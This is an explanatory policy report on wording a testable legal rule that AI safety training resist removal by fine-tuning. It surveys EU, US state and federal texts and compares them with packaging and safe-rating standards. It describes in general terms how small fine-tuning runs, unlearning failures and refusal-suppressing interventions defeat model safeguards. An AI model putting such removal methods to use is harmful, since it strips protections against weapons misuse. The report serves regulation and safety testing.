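# Writing a Legally Testable Requirement That Safety Training Resist Removal by Fine-Tuning

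## What a rule against removable safety training would have to specify

AI developers use safety training to make their models refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon, and avoid harmful answers in other ways. Someone who obtains a copy of a model can train it further, and a little further training is often enough to remove the refusals. Clever prompts and altered settings can get past them without any training. People who draft AI legislation have begun to ask for safeguards (measures against misuse, whether inside the model or around it) that resist removal, but it is difficult to word this requirement so that a regulator can test it and a court can apply it.

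### Weights, training and access

A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these as the strengths of the connections between the model's processing units. Inkling, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026).

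In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights each time the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, some of it possibly dangerous, and ordinarily has not been trained to refuse requests.

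Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it for safety training, among other things, by showing the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or by rewarding refusals and penalising harmful answers. Someone who has the weights and a file of examples in which the model complies with such requests can use the same kind of algorithm to shift the weights back towards compliance.

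A spending limit that rules out full fine-tuning of a large model may still easily cover low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual cheap method. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so it needs enough computer memory for both the whole model and the training calculations. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a grid of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns), so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only the *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in *B* and *A*, instead of the *dk* numbers in *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid and *r* = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or less than 1 percent.

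Other changes leave the weights as they are. A prompt is the text a user sends to the model, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Configuration means the settings a user or business can change without training: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), the sampling settings (how random the choice of words is) and the switches for filters. A filter is separate software that checks requests or answers and blocks harmful ones.

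How much of this a person can change depends on who holds the weights. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model. The table adapts the levels of access in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Access | What the user can change | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, through an app | Prompts and a few settings | Filter, monitor, suspend accounts, repair or withdraw the model |
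| Hosted, through a programming interface | Prompts, system prompt, sampling settings | The same |
| Hosted, with a fine-tuning service | All of that, plus the model's behaviour, by training on the user's own examples | The same, and screen the training examples |
| Open-weight | Everything, including the weights, the internal activity and any filters | Very little about copies that people have already downloaded |

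Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to the looser "open-source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. The weights are what matter for a rule about removal, because anyone who has them can tamper with the model, meaning change its weights or internal activity directly, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

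### Why further training can undo it

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier experiments that this knowledge is hard to remove. Safety training comes later and uses far less data. It mostly changes whether the model uses what it knows, without removing the knowledge.

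*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) compared three code-writing models before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. For each version, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to tell from the model's internal activity alone whether a request is harmful. They scored the probes by the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. After the harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with the vast majority of harmful requests, yet probes in their later layers still scored above 0.97. The information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones had survived, but it no longer reliably led to a refusal. Because the researchers trained new probes for each version, the result does not prove that the original safety mechanism was still intact.

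It also concerns the recognition of harmful requests, not the knowledge needed to fulfil them. Better evidence on that knowledge comes from "unlearning", a family of methods for deleting dangerous information from a trained model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reports that these methods have hidden the information instead of deleting it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated leading unlearning methods. Those examples could hardly have taught a model the missing information, so it was presumably still in the model.

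This is also why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove safety training. The fine-tuning does not have to teach the model anything new about weapons or hacking. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to break down the models' refusals.

### Refusal, capability and the safeguards around the model

A legislator could use "safety" to mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that it lacks dangerous capabilities, or that the filters, monitoring and account controls around it stop misuse, and each of these needs its own test.

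To test refusal, the tester sends the model a set of harmful requests and measures the share it fulfils. After an attack, this share is called the attack success rate. A model can score zero and still have all the knowledge needed to fulfil the requests.

Capability is what the model can do when it does not refuse. The tester has to remove refusals before measuring it, since a model that declines to answer a virology exam will score low even if it knows the answers. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. A real gap in capability lasts better than a refusal. Tse and colleagues write that "a capability that was never learned cannot be reactivated" by a downstream user, although a user can still give the model the missing information, for instance through a search tool. It is also unclear how far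 a developer can remove dangerous capabilities without removing others. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists as a research topic whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

A model can also fail every test of refusal without endangering anyone. A small, weak model may agree to every request for help with a weapon but produce nonsense. It would violate a rule that protects only refusal, while a highly capable model would comply if its refusals held up just long enough to pass the test.

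The safeguards around a model depend on who runs it. The provider of a hosted model can keep strong filters in place whatever the model itself would do, but Casper and colleagues point out that users of an open-weight model can trivially disable such tools. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. This is slightly overstated, because by their own account a gap in what the model learned also persists. A rule that requires only "safeguards" would let a hosted provider comply with measures that don't protect a downloaded copy.

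### The blanks in a testable rule

Suppose a clause reads "Safeguards shall be robust." A developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to its model as released, which fulfils 5 of them. The regulator's laboratory spends an afternoon fine-tuning a copy and sends it the same requests, and the copy fulfils 800. The developer replies that the copy can no longer hold a sensible conversation. Both sides may have measured correctly, but the clause gives a court no way to decide whose measurement counts.

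*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, applies the phrase "reasonably robust" to removal by fine-tuning. NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for people who specify spacecraft and their parts, lists "robust" as an unverifiable term, along with "safe", "sufficient", "adequate" and words ending in "-ly". Courts regularly interpret "reasonable", usually after something has gone wrong and with the help of expert witnesses. But such wording does not give a developer a test to run before release, or a regulator a result to enforce.

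The drafter first has to specify the protected behaviour, meaning the conduct that must survive fine-tuning. "Refusing harmful requests" is too broad, since it covers both insults and nerve agents. "Refusing help with the production of biological weapons" is closer, but it still needs a fixed set of test requests and a way of grading the answers, because a model can agree to help and then offer nothing useful. StrongREJECT, a common grading tool, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and on how specific and convincing it is. If the drafter wants the model to lack the capability rather than refuse to use it, the test has to measure dangerous skill instead.

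The rule must also specify what changes the tester may make to the model. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, compressing the weights to lower precision, and directly interfering with internal activity. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) includes a technique of that last kind that suppresses refusal without any training, so a rule limited to fine-tuning would miss it. The drafter must also decide whether the rule covers accidents. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing resistance to tampering, separates malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a business fine-tunes a model for some harmless job and unintentionally weakens its refusals. A rule about determined attackers needs harsher tests than one about accidents.

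The rule would have to specify the attacker's budget, meaning how much money, computing, data, time, skill and access the tester may use. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), an early attempt to state such a budget, assumes an attacker with limited computing power and gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). It also suggests an upper limit, since an attacker who could spend a large fraction of the cost of pre-training could simply build a model with no safeguards. The range between those two figures is enormous, and the choice of unit matters as much as the number. Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously count tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), steps, computing power and effort, and that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

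The rule must set a level of ordinary effort below which the safeguard has to hold. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a rule that demanded lasting refusal against unlimited effort would amount to a ban on open weights and ought to be called one. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Few Steps Further* that any fixed limit is a problem because the developer commits to a defence before release and the attacker picks a budget afterwards. They cite a rule of thumb from earlier security research that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

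The pass mark is the highest attack success rate, or the largest gain in dangerous capability, that the rule tolerates after the permitted attacks. It is meaningful only for a stated attack budget. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) illustrates this with jailbreaks. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts records a 100 percent success rate for both, even though the second took ten times as many attempts. A test that allows five attempts records 0 percent for the second model. If a drafter sets the pass mark but leaves the budget to the testing laboratory, the laboratory's choice of budget can decide whether a model passes.

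Last, the rule must specify how useful the model has to remain for an attack to count. Fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it agrees to harmful requests but can't help much with them. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, falls by no more than 10 percent. When they relaxed the limit to 20 percent, measured harmfulness rose, and with no limit, some models scored as harmful but had lost much of their ability. The choice of limit can therefore decide whether a model passes. It also affects how the rule treats self-destructing defences, which train a model so that harmful fine-tuning ruins its general abilities. Such a defence can pass under a 10 percent limit. Hossain and colleagues concede that some successful attacks may not require the model to stay useful. Someone who wants one narrow kind of help might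 not care that the model has become bad at everything else.

With the blanks filled, the requirement takes a fairly simple form. Write *M* for the released model and *M′* for a modified copy. Let *H* be the attack success rate on the protected requests, and *U* the score on the usefulness test. The model passes if

*H*(*M′*) ≤ *p* for every *M′* within budget *b* for which *U*(*M′*) ≥ (1 − *c*) × *U*(*M*),

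where *p* is the pass mark, *c* is the largest loss of usefulness at which an attack still counts, and the copies in question are those that an attacker can make with the permitted changes. No laboratory can try every such copy, so a real test looks for the worst one it can find.

"Safeguards shall be robust" includes none of these terms. A clause that did might read: "After any fine-tuning that costs no more than $1,000, the model shall fulfil no more than 5 percent of the requests in Annex A. A modified copy does not count if its score on the test in Annex B has fallen by more than 10 percent." These figures are arbitrary, and people would argue over each one. But the developer and the regulator described above could settle their dispute by adding up what the afternoon of fine-tuning cost and running the Annex B test on the modified copy.

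## What existing laws, codes and bills already say

Several laws, codes and bills written since 2024 mention fine-tuning or modified models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Future of Life Institute's model liability bill address the removal of safety training almost directly, but neither sets an attacker's budget or a pass mark. Some of the other texts contain exact figures for fine-tuning, but lawmakers use them to decide who is responsible for a modified model, not how hard safety training must be to remove.

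### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the EU market, to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic calculations). The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties another way.

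Measure 5.1 of the chapter requires signatories to implement appropriate safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Signatories must judge this in light of "the model's release and distribution strategy". Of the provisions discussed here, this is the closest to a tamper-resistance duty with legal consequences.

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "sufficiently", so its meaning has to come from the purpose of the mitigations, which is to keep systemic risk acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, normally as measurable tiers of capability. The criteria must include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, mitigations being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The signatory then justifies its conclusion in a report to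 the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, describing each mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and where it falls short. In effect, the signatory proposes what counts as sufficient, subject to objection from the AI Office.

The developer in the earlier example, whose model lost its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning, would not have fallen short of any numerical threshold in the code. The AI Office could argue that refusals are not sufficiently robust if they can be removed in an afternoon. The developer could reply that its model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, so its safety case never depended on the refusals. The code allows that answer if the capability tests support it.

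Appendix 3.3 of the chapter also requires signatories to test their mitigations under adversarial pressure, again with fine-tuning attacks as an example. The more their claim of acceptable risk relies on those mitigations, the more thorough the testing must be. A developer that concedes its model could help with a biological weapon, and relies on refusals to prevent this, must test those refusals thoroughly.

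Appendix 3.2 comes closest to specifying an attacker's budget. Evaluators must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" could, and the listed techniques include fine-tuning. But the signatory writes the scenario, and a scenario about a lone amateur with one rented chip requires a far cheaper test than one about a well-funded group with machine-learning engineers.

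Under Appendix 3, testers should have a doctorate, equivalent experience or a few years of relevant work. They should get access to the model's internal activity where appropriate, and to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks, but that includes designing, debugging, running and analysing an evaluation, so a team could spend 19 days preparing and only one attacking the model. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe or an early search finds nobody qualified.

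Elsewhere, the chapter does define an attacker's budget, but for theft. Signatories must protect unreleased weights against "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Under this definition, the attackers start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. The code therefore shows that a legal text can specify money, people, skill, time and access in a few lines.

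Before a developer publishes a model's weights, the code calls for security that can withstand a €1 million attempt to steal them. This protection ends on publication, because anyone can then download the weights. The only remaining protection against fine-tuning is whatever "sufficiently robust" requires.

The phrase about release strategy matters most at that point. It is better read as requiring more of a developer that publishes its weights, although it could also be read as requiring less, since such a developer cannot rely on filters or account controls. Under the chapter's recitals, every measure should be interpreted by its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and publishing weights removes most of the other protections. The chapter's examples of mitigations fit this reading. They include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and "not making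 the model parameters publicly available for download initially". A hosted provider could therefore satisfy Measure 5.1 with strong filters around a model whose refusals would not survive fine-tuning, as long as outsiders cannot fine-tune it. An open-weight developer has far fewer options, one of which is to delay the release.

The chapter only outlines the protected behaviour. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A tester would still have to turn these into requests and grading rules. The AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers a much narrower harm, the creation of sexual images of real people without their consent. A tester could write requests for that harm far more easily than for "harmful manipulation".

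### The model liability bill

The Future of Life Institute's bill would instead make the most capable AI models "products" under a state's product liability law, so that people harmed by a defective model could sue its developer as a manufacturer. The bill is a template for state legislatures and has no legal force unless one adopts it.

Section 7(c)(4) lists guardrails, refusals and output filters that are reasonably robust against several threats, including "removal of safety training through fine-tuning". Tsalidis makes this one of the factors a court "shall consider" when deciding whether a model was defective, rather than a free-standing duty. A regulator could not fine a developer under this clause just because a test before release showed that the model's refusals were easy to remove. Someone would first have to suffer harm and bring a case. The court would then weigh the safeguards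 alongside the developer's risk management, testing and information security, and how well people could control the model. The list is also open-ended, so a court could find a model defective even if its refusals were robust, or find no defect even if they were not.

The wording also leaves courts to decide what "foreseeable" applies to. The clause refers to "foreseeable circumvention" and then lists jailbreaking, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads) and removal by fine-tuning. A developer would argue that "foreseeable" applies to every item, so the safeguards need only withstand removal methods known at the time of release. A claimant would argue that it applies only to "circumvention". The dispute hardly matters for ordinary fine-tuning, which is well known in the field, but it would matter for a new technique that appeared a month after release.

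Under section 7(d)(2), the court also considers whether sufficiently independent and expert people had the time and access to look for foreseeable failures, including "removal of safeguards through fine-tuning where weights are or may be released". The words "may be" cover a hosted model whose developer plans to release its weights later. Like the EU code, the section gives no figure for time, money or computing.

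The bill also has a "substantial alteration" exception, which can relieve a developer of responsibility for a model that someone else has changed. The developer must show that the alteration materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risk profile in a way that was not reasonably foreseeable at release or at the last update. It must also show that the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to attach responsibility to it. If the developer shows both, the person who altered the model becomes the manufacturer for that harm.

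Section 3(8) greatly narrows the exception. Routine fine-tuning, ordinary prompt configuration and connecting a model to a source of documents do not count as substantial alteration. The broadest exclusion covers any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes away its refusals and uses the stripped model to make a toxin that injures several people. The injured people sue the original developer, which replies that the stripped copy is no longer its product. Under section 5(c), the developer bears the burden of showing that a substantial alteration and the causal link are both more likely than not. It would probably fail, because any developer that publishes weights should know that people will use them this way, though lawyers could argue about whether stripping a model is "routine" fine-tuning.

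The injured people would still have to prove that the model was defective. The bill leaves that question to existing state law, which ordinarily puts the burden of proof on the claimant. The bill does help claimants with evidence. Developers must keep test results and other records for at least six years, and a court may draw an adverse inference if they cannot produce them. A developer that never tested resistance to fine-tuning would have no results to produce on that point, which could weaken its defense.

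The exception might occasionally reward careful work. If a developer's testers spent months trying and failing to remove its model's safety training, and an outsider then found an inexpensive method that nobody had anticipated, the developer could argue with some force that the modification was unforeseeable. It could not do so if a well-known attack had removed the model's refusals.

Section 6(d) matters to a drafter who wants a numerical test because compliance with a government regulation or a voluntary standard does not by itself defeat liability. If a state adopted this bill alongside a rule with a $1,000 attack budget, a model could pass the regulator's test and a jury could still find it defective. Under section 7(a), courts must consider the state of the art at the time, but adherence to it does not rule out a defect where the model fell short of the listed practices.

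### Who is responsible for a modified model

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a more direct duty on developers of very large models. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. The duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies that other people had modified, so a developer could not have met it simply by showing that the version it released refused every dangerous request.

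The bill also limited how far that responsibility went. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and whoever made it took on a developer's duties. Smaller projects were meant to remain the original developer's responsibility. The original developer had to take reasonable care about these cheaper modifications but did not have to guarantee that its safeguards would survive all of them, so the $10 million threshold did not work as an attacker's budget that the safeguards had to withstand.

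The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models draw a similar line for the AI Act. Someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If they cannot find out how much computing power that was, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

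Removing safety training by fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the Commission's fallback threshold. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is more than 500,000 times higher, and many removal attacks use much less text. A person who strips a model and posts the result online will therefore almost never become a provider under the guidelines. The Act's risk duties for that model stay with the company that trained it, which may not know that the stripped copy exists.

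Using either threshold for a tamper test would be a mistake. Each covers modifications so large that they resemble building a new model, and no safety training could reasonably be expected to survive them.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is less clear about who is responsible. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a hobbyist spends $50 fine-tuning a downloaded model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the original run counts towards the total, the hobbyist has arguably trained a frontier model and must publish a risk report before sharing it. If only the hobbyist's own computing counts, the hobbyist has no such duty. The second reading is more sensible, since the bill is plainly aimed at large companies,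 but the definition could support either.

The frontier provisions grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on that draft, even the lowest category of developer needed $50 million in annual revenue as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, so a hobbyist would clearly have been exempt. The later bill's lowest category covers "any entity" that has trained or begun to train such a model, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

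### Laws that rely on the developer's own framework

Enacted American laws mostly require developers to write down how they manage risk and then follow what they wrote. California's SB 53, signed a year after the veto of SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations, and to report serious incidents. The law omits SB 1047's duty of care for modified copies and does not specify how well a model's refusals must withstand fine-tuning.

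The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to describe how they test whether a model could be modified in a way that increases the risk of critical harm. It would also have barred them from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

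A framework law can still produce an enforceable figure if a developer volunteers one. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Suppose the developer promised in its framework that no attack costing less than $10,000 would raise the model's compliance with biological weapons requests above 5 percent. In the yearly audit the bill requires, an outside auditor could check whether the developer had run the tests it promised. If it had not, the government could seek up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. But a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise "robust safeguards" instead, because a precise promise about tamper resistance is easier to break and so carries more legal risk.

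LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. One provision bears directly on fine-tuning: the developer must publish a report on any "substantial modification" before or at the moment it takes effect, including any risk assessments made under its framework. A substantial modification is a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing its weights or enabling a new fine-tuning capability. The term, which covers the developer's own decisions, is easy to confuse with "substantial alteration" in the liability bill, which covers what an outsider does to a model and can release the developer from responsibility.

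The bill applies at the right moment, since a developer cannot take back published weights. But its definition of a substantial change is circular, because a change counts as substantial if it calls for a risk assessment. The bill leaves the criteria for recognising such a change to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. Those regulations could require developers to attempt a fine-tuning attack before any release of weights, or accept a few paragraphs of reasoning instead.

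For the biggest companies, the bill adds independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Each applicant must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use. The department can revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete, or if models the organisation verified turn out to be inadequately protected. This is a plausible way to set details such as the attack budget outside the statute, because a licensing office can change them faster than Congress can.

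The requirement has two weaknesses. The developer chooses which licensed organisation to retain, so companies will tend to choose the one with the easiest test unless the regulations set a common minimum. The requirement also applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over three years, so a smaller company could release a powerful open-weight model without having to meet it.

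Under the bill, the verifiers would accept mitigation when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with easily removed refusals could therefore pass if its expected benefits were large enough, even if a model with much stronger refusals but small benefits failed. An attack success rate would be evidence in that comparison but would not decide the result by itself.

Developers often argue that a stripped model adds no risk if its answers are available elsewhere. The bill addresses this argument, so a tamper test would not have to. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's stripped model.

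The newest federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced in November 2026. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Act would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger protections. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning, though critics have made claims about what the proposal would mean for people who fine-tune models. Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The Act's effect on modified models will depend on how the bill defines "developer" and "model". The emergency power could do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

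The table compares the texts with the blanks that a testable rule has to fill.

| Text | Legal status | What must resist what | Blanks left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Measure 5.1 | Voluntary route to compliance with the binding AI Act | Safety mitigations must be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking | Budget, ordinary effort, pass mark and usefulness limit; protected behaviour given only as four broad risks |
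| EU guidelines on modifiers | Commission guidance on the AI Act | Nothing; they decide when a modifier becomes a provider | All, since they do not set a test |
| Future of Life Institute liability bill | Model bill with no legal force | Refusals, guardrails and filters must be "reasonably robust" against jailbreaks and removal by fine-tuning, as one factor in judging a defect | Budget, ordinary effort, pass mark and usefulness limit; protected behaviour left to the case |
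| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Safeguards must prevent critical harm, including harm from modified copies, so far as reasonable care allows | Budget, ordinary effort, pass mark and usefulness limit |
| California SB 53 | In force | No set level of resistance; large developers follow their own published frameworks | All, unless the developer fills them |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | The same | The same |
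| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; source of the FRONTIER Act | Frontier provisions taken up in the FRONTIER Act | See the next row |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill pending in the House | Developers must report on risk when they release weights or enable fine-tuning | Test methods left to regulations and licensed verifiers; acceptable risk depends on a model's benefits |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline announced in November 2026 | Safety frameworks and outside checks, with no stated level of resistance in the announcement | All, in the announcement |

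## How other laws test resistance to tampering

Regulators of medicine bottles, safes, engines and radios have had to decide how much resistance to tampering to require. Some wrote a fixed test that specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. Others listed factors, such as time and skill, for officials or courts to weigh. Manufacturers know in advance what they have to pass if the test is fixed. A list of factors can cover methods that nobody foresaw, but it leaves more room for dispute. In August 2026, a federal judge held one such list in American firearms law unconstitutionally vague.

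### Child-resistant packaging

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 governs the packaging of many medicines and household chemicals in the United States. Its regulations, collected in *Poison Prevention Packaging* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require a package to be "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but not difficult for normal adults to use. The package need not prevent every child from opening it. This wording alone is no more precise than "sufficiently robust", but sections 1700.15 and 1700.20 provide a test for it.

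Tests of child-resistant packaging use children aged 42 to 51 months, in groups of 50. A tester seats them in pairs in a familiar place, such as their nursery school, hands them identical packages and asks them to open them. They may bang or pry the packages, talk about them and watch each other. After five minutes, unless both children have succeeded, the tester opens another package in front of them without explaining how. If either child hasn't tried using their teeth, the tester says they can. The pair then gets five more minutes. At least 85 percent of the children must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten.

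The number of children depends on how clear the result is.

| Children tested so far | Openings in first 5 minutes: pass / test more / fail | Openings in full 10 minutes: pass / test more / fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 / 4–10 / 11 or more | 0–5 / 6–14 / 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 / 11–18 / 19 or more | 6–15 / 16–24 / 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 / 19–25 / 26 or more | 16–25 / 26–34 / 35 or more |
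| 200 | 19–30 / none / 31 or more | 26–40 / none / 41 or more |

The last row matches the headline percentages, since 30 openings among 200 children is 15 percent and 40 is 20 percent. The first row is much stricter, at 6 and 10 percent, because a small panel can give a misleading result. If 15 percent of all children could open a package in five minutes, and each child's result were independent, a panel of 50 would have about a 5 percent chance of producing three or fewer openings. A laboratory that attacks a model only a few times has the same problem, and a rule for AI could address it by requiring a clearer result from a short test and more attacks when the result is close.

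A separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 then tries the package. Each person gets five minutes to open and close one package, following the printed instructions, and one minute to open and close a second. At least 90 percent must open the first in time and both open and properly close the second. People who fail with the first package are left out of the results if they also struggle with ordinary caps.

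Without the adult test, a welded steel box would pass as child-resistant packaging. The pass condition for AI models set out earlier has no equivalent to that test. Its usefulness score applies only to the modified copy, so a developer could pass by releasing a model that refuses nearly everything, or one that nobody can fine-tune for legitimate work. A rule modelled on packaging would add a second pass mark for how well the released model serves ordinary users.

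Some smaller provisions of the child-resistant packaging test also have close equivalents for AI models. The tester must first remove any tamper-resistant feature or outer package that is not part of the child-resistant design, just as someone testing an open-weight model would switch off any filters that a user could switch off. The package must keep working for the number of openings customary for its size and contents. For a model, that would mean refusals that survive ordinary, harmless fine-tuning. For pills in individual blisters, the test counts a failure only when a child reaches an amount that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, or more than eight units, whichever is lower. A grader of AI answers could similarly check whether a partial answer contains enough to help anyone.

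The test for child-resistant packaging dates from 1973 and received its first serious correction 22 years later. In the Federal Register (1994), the Consumer Product Safety Commission explained that it had written the original requirements before such packaging was common, and so without data from actual use. The adults on the original panel were 18 to 45. The revision in the Federal Register (1995) substituted the older panel for most products, to make the packages easier for adults to use properly, and introduced the step-by-step child test. An AI rule would need serious correction sooner than this test did.

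### Safes

A safe's rating roughly describes which tools it resists and for how long. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687, sorts safes into classes with names such as TL-15 and TRTL-30X6. "TL" means the safe resists tools, "TR" adds cutting torches, the number is the length of the attack in minutes, and "X6" means the testers attack the body as well as the door. The top class, TXTL-60X6, adds explosives.

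According to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a dealer's guide, a TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack with common hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and pressure devices. For a TL-30 safe, the testers get 30 minutes and may also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The safe fails if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, and the testers have the blueprints and can take a safe apart beforehand. The rating therefore doesn't predict how long a burglary takes, and the dealer's own safecrackers often need between one and eight hours to open a customer's safe.

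Counting only working time makes sense for AI too, because once somebody publishes a way to get around a defence, later attackers can skip the research behind it. But it can make a defence look weaker than it was on the day of release, when a ten-minute fine-tuning run may have depended on a month of that research.

Another standard, UL 1037, has a similar scheme for gun safes. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, the first level is a five-minute attack by one technician with common hand tools, and the second is a ten-minute attack by two technicians with more aggressive tools. The third also lasts ten minutes, but the technicians get the most advanced tools and need to make only a two-square-inch hole. Intertek's *UL 1037* specifies that the second level limits drills to half an inch in diameter and requires two experienced operators under a test director.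 Disputes over the meaning of "common" or "experienced" would probably matter less than the dispute over "sufficiently robust".

These are private standards, but lawmakers can borrow them. California, the dealer's guide reports, accepts a UL listing as one way for a gun safe to meet the state's requirements. Federal drug rules put the figures directly into the regulation. In the 2002 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, a safe for small quantities of the most tightly controlled drugs must offer, or match, the following protection:

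- 10 man-minutes against forced entry
- 30 man-minutes against surreptitious entry
- 20 man-hours against lock manipulation
- 20 man-hours against radiological techniques, such as X-raying the lock

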